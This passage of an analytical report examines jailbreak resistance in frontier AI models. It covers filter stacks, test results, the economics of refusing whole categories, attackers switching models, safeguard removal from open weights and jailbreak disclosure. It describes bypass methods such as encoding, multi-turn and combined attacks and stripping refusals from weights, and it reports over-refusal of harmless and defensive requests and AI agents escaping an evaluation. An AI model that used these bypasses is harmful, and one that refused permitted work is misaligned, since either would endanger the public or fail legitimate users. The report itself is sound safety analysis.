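A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those requests were presumably harmful. But false alarms don't affect all users equally. If 1% of all requests were about biology and the filter refused only biology requests, it would refuse 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

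The filters on Claude Fable 5 were strict enough for ordinary users to notice. In June 2026, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless requests.

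Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks added nothing to safety. FAR.AI's July tests scored only harmful requests, so they don't show how much of Fable 5's resistance came from a tendency to block harmless ones too.

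### Repairs and monitoring

Filters also let a company respond to a new jailbreak without retraining the whole model. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic suspended both models but called the jailbreak narrow and said no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance.

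*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its finding of no universal jailbreaks applies to the repaired system.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives the example of criminals using a company's stolen login details, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. Anthropic plans to do this with data stored in systems that the customer controls. Similar monitoring might catch someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, but only if the monitor can link the accounts that the questions come from.

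### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI's published system for biology also has two stages, but they work differently from Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first stage as a fast classifier that decides whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second check that takes more compute follows. Because the first stage looks only at the topic, it doesn't have to judge the user's purpose, which many disguises are meant to hide. The drawback is that the second check also has to run on harmless biology content, such as students' homework.

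Google has disclosed less that would explain its results. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) lists Google DeepMind among the developers that had pledged to add layered defences like those on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. By July 2026, Google's Rohin Shah was describing several layers of protection, which fits the biology filter that FAR.AI encountered. Google may therefore trail the two leading companies because its layers cover fewer subjects and it has tested them less well.

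### Reasoning about the rules

Developers can also train the model itself to consider its safety rules before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3. This method, called deliberative alignment, addresses a weakness of ordinary refusal training. A model that has only seen examples of requests to refuse may not recognise a harmful request disguised in a new way, but one that has learned the rules might work out that they still apply.

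Timm and colleagues report that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, because the model has more chance to detect a trick and a monitor has more text to check. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast also succeeded half as often with reasoning switched on.

The amount of reasoning doesn't explain why the four models FAR.AI tested performed differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 ran at their highest available reasoning settings and still did worse than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI first screened at a medium setting. How long a model reasons probably matters less than what it has learned to look for. Even training a model on the rules leaves gaps. For example, o3 failed mainly on encoded text.

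### FAR.AI's five recommendations

Timm and colleagues recommend five measures, based on defences that companies already use and on FAR.AI's experience attacking models. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported recommendation is to put independent filters on inputs and outputs, since Anthropic tested the same model with and without its classifiers. Timm and colleagues add that filters should decode common codes, read text in images, and take earlier messages into account. Earlier messages matter because many models in Cisco's tests did worse in conversations than on single prompts.

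Developers should also monitor the model's internal signals. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is direct evidence that this works. The approach also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that small models often detect the harm in a request even when a jailbreak succeeds.

The third measure is to monitor the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that the model is about to help with something harmful even if its final answer is encoded. Users don't normally see this reasoning, so developers needn't train the model to follow users' instructions about how the reasoning is written. That could make the reasoning harder for an attacker to disguise. Timm and colleagues argue for this approach but don't measure how many attacks it would stop.

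Another proposal is to strengthen the instruction hierarchy by training models to rank their developers' rules above anything a user says. In OpenAI's tutoring test, Claude Sonnet 4 often acted on users' claims that the rules had changed. This shows that the problem exists, but not that the training would solve it.

Finally, developers should test combinations of attacks, because FAR.AI succeeded with them against Gemini and Grok. Timm and colleagues suggest turning each new jailbreak into a reusable template for later tests. Developers can use the results to find which attacks the other layers miss, though testing alone doesn't protect a model.

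### Layers that fail together

Simple calculations of how much protection layers add assume that an attacker does nothing to make the layers fail together. McKenzie and colleagues found that a layered defence that had stopped standard attacks on clearly dangerous requests often failed against an attack designed for layered defences. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker could also get past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

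Layers are still useful despite these findings, because an attack that takes experts weeks to develop is out of reach for most people and gives a company more time to notice it. But multiplying the miss rates of separate filters can greatly exaggerate how well a system will resist someone who has studied it.

### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answer

An attacker who gets past every layer of defense still needs a correct answer. Complicated jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. When Cunningham and colleagues used two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

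In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this still protects newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly about biology, and compared the scores with those of the same models without a jailbreak:

loss = (normal score − jailbroken score) ÷ normal score

Each question was asked in ten ways, and the best result was kept for each jailbreak and benchmark, since a determined attacker would do the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning at the maximum setting, lost 7.7%.

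Much of the difference arose because Opus 4.5 could decode some requests that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model can't answer a coded question without decoding it. Reasoning may therefore make a model harder to jailbreak but more useful to an attacker who succeeds.

The percentages probably understate how much ability the models lost, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model's score falls from 60% to 40% on questions with four options. It has lost a third of its score, but guessing alone would earn 25%, so it has lost 20 of the 35 points it scored above chance. This affects Haiku's figure more than Opus's, because Opus lost an average of only 7.1 percentage points.

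Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average performance loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic biology task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Jailbroken models may be less useful for long projects than these multiple-choice results suggest.

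The study covered only Claude models and used harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous ones, and Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks. Still, almost every jailbreak degraded the answers of more capable models less, so this degradation is likely to offer less protection against complex attacks as models improve. Capability is only weakly linked to resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't count on it to make up for the lost protection. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe to release.

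## Refusing whole categories as a long-term policy

Jailbreak tests measure how well a developer enforces its refusals. Whether the developer should refuse a whole category depends on how much harm the refusals prevent and how much useful work they block, and few of the tests measure either.

To keep enforcement separate from policy, suppose that a share q of the requests in some category come from people who would misuse the answer. Each misuse would do harm worth H, and a refusal prevents it with probability s. A refusal also costs each honest user B on average. Refusing the whole category then does more good than harm if

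q × s × H > (1 − q) × B

If one request in 100,000 is malicious, each misuse would do $10 million of harm and refusals prevent half of it, the left side is

0.00001 × 0.5 × $10,000,000 = $50

per request. The rule is worth having if it costs the average honest user less than about $50. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, H is so large that the rule passes even if almost nobody who asks is malicious.

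A successful jailbreak lowers s but doesn't change the other quantities. It is therefore a reason to enforce the rule better, and becomes a reason to drop it only if s stays so low that the rule inconveniences honest users for almost no protection. One way to judge the policy itself is to imagine perfect enforcement. Most people would be happy with a system that never explains how to make a nerve agent, but one that never answers a virology question would be a nuisance to nurses and students, and better enforcement would make this worse.

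### The case for a fixed line

A fixed rule lets users and regulators know in advance what the system will do. It is also easy to audit, because an auditor only has to check whether a request belongs to the category and whether the system declined it. If the policy is to weigh each case, the auditor has to redo the weighing, and people may disagree about the result. The human reviewers in the MLCommons study agreed less on whether a reply would help someone carry out a harmful act than on the overall verdict. This is only mild evidence that fixed rules are easier to audit, because the reviewers weren't applying one.

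The strongest argument for refusing whole categories is that an attacker can't get around a rule without exceptions by falsely claiming to qualify for one. A chatbot usually can't check whether a user is really a toxicologist, so an exception for toxicologists is in practice an exception for anyone who pretends to be one.

But a model can still break a rule that has no exceptions. In OpenAI's tutoring test, the instruction not to reveal the answer was already a fixed rule, and most of the models broke it in response to calm claims of authority. A separate filter should resist such claims better because it is designed to classify text, not to weigh the user's reasons.

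The best-defended systems show that developers can make refusals hard to get around. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to break one model. These results don't show that refusals have to be broad. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is as robust as its predecessor although it blocks far fewer requests, which suggests that narrower refusals can be just as hard to get around.

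Nor do they show that the line is unbreakable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The case against it

A system can refuse a category of requests only if it can recognise them, and broad categories are easier to recognise. A filter can detect that a question is about viruses much more reliably than it can detect that an answer would help someone build a weapon. But refusing a broad category also blocks far more honest users. A narrower category blocks fewer of them but is harder to recognise, and jailbreaks that disguise a request are designed to exploit that difficulty.

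Some developers avoid the problem by having their models refuse according to the user's stated purpose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model that appears to work this way, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software) without an openly malicious framing.

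The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks resembled the ten exploit tasks and didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than American ones.

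Neither result counts against categorical refusal, because GLM-5.2 evidently doesn't refuse exploit development as a category. If anything, the results show the weakness of judging requests by their stated purpose, since an attacker can leave the purpose out. A properly enforced categorical rule would have stopped all ten exploit tasks.

It would also have stopped defenders of computer systems, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. When intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help the company respond. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The intruders were AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's evaluations, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

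We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but it is easy to see why it would. Anyone investigating a break-in has to show the model the attacker's code and commands, which look much like the material a cyber filter is meant to block. Benchmarks of over-refusal, such as the harmless prompts that FORTRESS pairs with its harmful ones, measure how often a model makes this kind of mistake but not how much harm each mistake does, and a refusal in the middle of an attack does more harm than most.

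The benefits at stake in cybersecurity are large. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A rule against all vulnerability research would have prevented that work. Very few people have a comparable need to know how to make a nerve agent, so refusing the whole category can be right for chemical weapons and wrong for hacking.

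Critics also point out that refusal can't stop someone who assembles something harmful from the answers to separate, harmless requests. This limit applies to any policy that judges messages one at a time. Refusing a broader category would catch more of these requests, but it would also block more honest users.

### Attackers who change models

So far, s has depended only on how well one company enforces its rule. But an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If several models are good enough for the task, then

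attacker's price = lowest cost of breaking any of them

The table applies this to FAR.AI's average costs of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Situation | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacker's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | $58 | $278 | above $14,200 | $58 |
| Claude and GPT become twice as hard to break | $58 | $278 | above $28,400 | $58 |
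| Grok matches Claude and GPT | above $14,200 | $278 | above $14,200 | $278 |
| Grok and Gemini both match them | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

Doubling the cost of breaking the two strongest models doesn't change this attacker's overall cost. Improving Grok alone raises it by $220, and improving Gemini alone adds nothing, because breaking Grok would still cost $58. The overall cost rises substantially only if both companies improve their models, so each has little reason to go first if it cares only about that cost. The bound of $14,200 is probably too high, but the pattern would be the same at about $1,100.

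An attacker who doesn't know which model is weakest pays more, but not much more. Suppose the costs are fixed, and the attacker tries the four models in random order and gives up on each after spending $300. On average, two thirds of a strong model comes before the first weak one, and the weak one is equally likely to be Grok or Gemini. The expected cost is

2/3 × $300 + ($58 + $278)/2 = $200 + $168 = $368

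Public rankings remove even this small obstacle, though they also put pressure on the companies at the bottom.

Switching can change whether a refusal rule is worthwhile at all. In the earlier example, refusals prevented half of the misuse and were worth $50 per request. If most of the refused attackers succeed elsewhere, so that refusals prevent only 2% of it, they are worth

0.00001 × 0.02 × $10,000,000 = $2

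The company's rule and its enforcement haven't changed, but the rule now does more harm than good if it costs the average honest user more than $2. Honest users can also switch models, as Hugging Face did, so B may fall too. But they are less likely than a determined criminal to know which model will help them, and some employers allow only one.

Switching models is probably harder than the table implies. It may also help less in biology than in other domains, though FAR.AI's own accounts conflict. Its technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but according to its launch statement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. Based on the technical report's figures, someone using the same 1,500 attacks would have gained nothing in biology by changing models.

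Each attempt also carries some risk for the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which attackers may find a weak model, settle for something less severe, or draw enough attention for security staff to catch them. Refusals help by forcing attackers to make more attempts, though some will persist anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

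### How long a lead in capability lasts

The most important reply is that models aren't interchangeable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, by the US and UK government institutes in July 2026. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 exploit tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. An attacker who needed that ability couldn't have got it from Kimi K3 with any jailbreak. Such an attacker has to use a model that has the ability, so the refusals set by the developers of those models matter a great deal.

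Closed models have a short lead over open-weight models on cyber tasks, and it seems to be shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, fits this estimate. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared it with Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced that model. On the public exploit benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs (12.2%) and Mythos in 56 (13.7%), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The difference of 1.5 points is within the 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the two models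 are indistinguishable on this test.

Strict refusals on the leading closed models may therefore give defenders a few months before a similar ability is available elsewhere. Software companies can use that time to fix many flaws, as the Glasswing findings suggest. The delay is probably worth less in biology, because developing and stockpiling vaccines takes much longer than releasing a software update.

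### Models that anyone can download

Attackers can edit an open-weight model as well as prompt it. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3, as released, refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. When Anthropic's researchers altered downloaded copies to remove their refusals, the refusal rate fell to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. A categorical rule that exists only in the model's training offers little protection against someone who can edit the model.

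Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with several simple techniques, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time, and they report that the attacks failed on safeguarded Claude models. The results differ partly because outsiders can't edit Claude. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and benefits if open-weight models look dangerous. But CAISI, which sells no products, makes the same basic point about GLM-5.2. People who run that model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreak prompts, so prompt-based tests understate how easy it is to misuse.

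The problem probably grows as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) measured how much models' dangerous capabilities increase when their safeguards are removed. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters on biochemical and cyber tasks, and the increase was greater in larger models. These models are old, but it should still be true that removing refusals doesn't reveal much if a model has little dangerous knowledge.

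Running an edited model adds to the expense of editing it. Tom's Hardware notes that an altered GLM-5.3 would need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. That would deter someone with a laptop more than a well-funded criminal group, which could rent the hardware.

Closed developers still have reason to refuse as long as their models are more capable or easier to use than freely available ones, since refusals keep some attackers away from the best tools. But the argument for strictness weakens for any task that a freely available model already performs well, because a refusal then mostly inconveniences people who prefer not to run their own model.

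One response is to restrict the release of the most capable open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several degrees of openness, which developers would choose between based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Z.ai took a small step in this direction with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is little time to fix widely used software. A release policy also has the same weakness as a refusal policy, because a single developer that ignores it can make a capable model available to everyone.

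### Other ways to draw the line

OpenAI's safe-completions approach puts limits on the model's answer instead of the user's request. A model can explain how a flu vaccine works, but it should leave out details that would make a virus more dangerous, whoever is asking. Lying about the purpose of a request helps an attacker less, because the answer has to be safe whether or not the claim is true. A developer can still set a fixed limit by classifying all detailed weapon instructions as unsafe.

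A model that gives a safe-completion instead of a refusal has to recognise dangerous material in its own writing. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) found that the alternatives a model offers in place of a refusal can leak harmful content. A flat refusal avoids this risk because it offers no alternative. Safe-completions therefore seem best suited to subjects where a small leak does little damage and a partial answer is useful to many people. They also don't stop an attacker from combining harmless pieces of information into something harmful, and may even provide more of those pieces.

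Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude sets a few absolute limits and leaves the rest to judgement. (It is a broad statement of how Claude should behave, not the list of rules Anthropic used to train its classifiers.) Absolute limits make sense where one misuse could be catastrophic and few honest users need the answer, while judgement makes sense where misuse does limited harm and many people have good reasons to ask.

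The drawback is that a person or system still has to decide whether the limit applies to a request. An attacker who can't argue with the limit can try to disguise a request so that the limit doesn't seem to apply. For example, a family might forbid its assistant from ever revealing Mia's present but let it use its judgement about the shopping list. Mia could then ask which items on the list have wheels. Keeping the absolute limits few and clear makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't prevent them all.

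Verified access reduces the cost to honest users by letting professionals prove who they are. If a flat refusal costs honest users an average of $100 and would prevent $50 of harm per request, it isn't worthwhile. If verification restores full access for the people who bear 80% of that cost, the remaining cost is

0.2 × $100 = $20

and refusing everyone else becomes worthwhile. Project Glasswing is an example of such access, and so is Z.ai's arrangement with its security partners.

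Verification is slow and favours people who work for established institutions. Independent researchers, students and small firms may have trouble qualifying. A company under attack can't wait for approval, so it would have to apply in advance. Criminals also have a reason to steal verified accounts, since a stolen login gives them the access that the screening was meant to prevent.

Account monitoring helps with that problem and with requests that are dangerous only in combination. It works less well when a single answer is enough to do serious harm, because the company then acts too late. Someone who spreads the questions over several companies is also harder to spot, because each company sees only some of them. Nobody can monitor a model that a user runs on their own computer.

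A more drastic option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A jailbreak can't extract facts that a model never learned, even if someone downloads the model and strips out its refusals. However, honest researchers lose the knowledge too, and an attacker can supply the missing documents or connect the model to a search engine. Removal also seems better suited to specialised facts than to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that some methods can meaningfully reduce the risks of such models.

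A developer can combine these measures. For example, it could leave the most dangerous laboratory methods out of the training data, refuse any remaining requests for weapon instructions, and let verified security staff use the model's full cyber abilities.

### Common standards

If attackers only need to jailbreak the least resistant model that can do the task, the most valuable policies are those that raise the minimum level of resistance across models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is one attempt to do this. Its launch statement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, and use it to decide which models and domains most need testing.

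GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for biology. Under them, developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks for each kind of biological risk, and what share of harmless prompts they wrongly block, so readers could see if a company had passed by refusing everything. Developers would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. Performance after a bypass matters because jailbreaks degrade the answers of stronger models less.

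Under GovAI's proposals, a company would have to report on each major version of a product, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers or on different platforms. Safeguards would become stricter as models became more useful for biological work, and companies would report how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. Vetted researchers could get access with fewer restrictions but extra oversight.

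This is a better basis for judging categorical refusal than an attack success rate alone, since it covers both the harm prevented and the work blocked. It is still incomplete. GovAI acknowledges that current tests focus on the model and don't cover every other protection, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to combine results for the model and these other protections into overall "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a product is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. The report has not been formally peer reviewed. A standard also helps only if the developers of the weakest models adopt it or governments require them to.

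### Reporting jailbreaks safely

Even a well-chosen line between refused and allowed requests will have gaps, and outside researchers often find them first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these researchers frequently have no safe way to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that can prevent them from ever discussing their findings. It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade the severity of each report themselves, usually by criteria they don't publish.

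Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had drawn out detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing such problems requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue.

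They propose that developers accept reports year-round, publish their severity criteria, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or had reasonable time to do so. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and any other affected company. Anthropic already does much of this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and share it with other developers.

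In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company at once. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that center's process. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, so it might benefit from a clearing house, but the examples of missing or restrictive reporting channels don't depend on that interest.

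Sharing reports between companies would make it harder for an attacker to take a jailbreak that one company has blocked and use it on another company's model. It would do much less for open-weight models. Z.ai can publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it.
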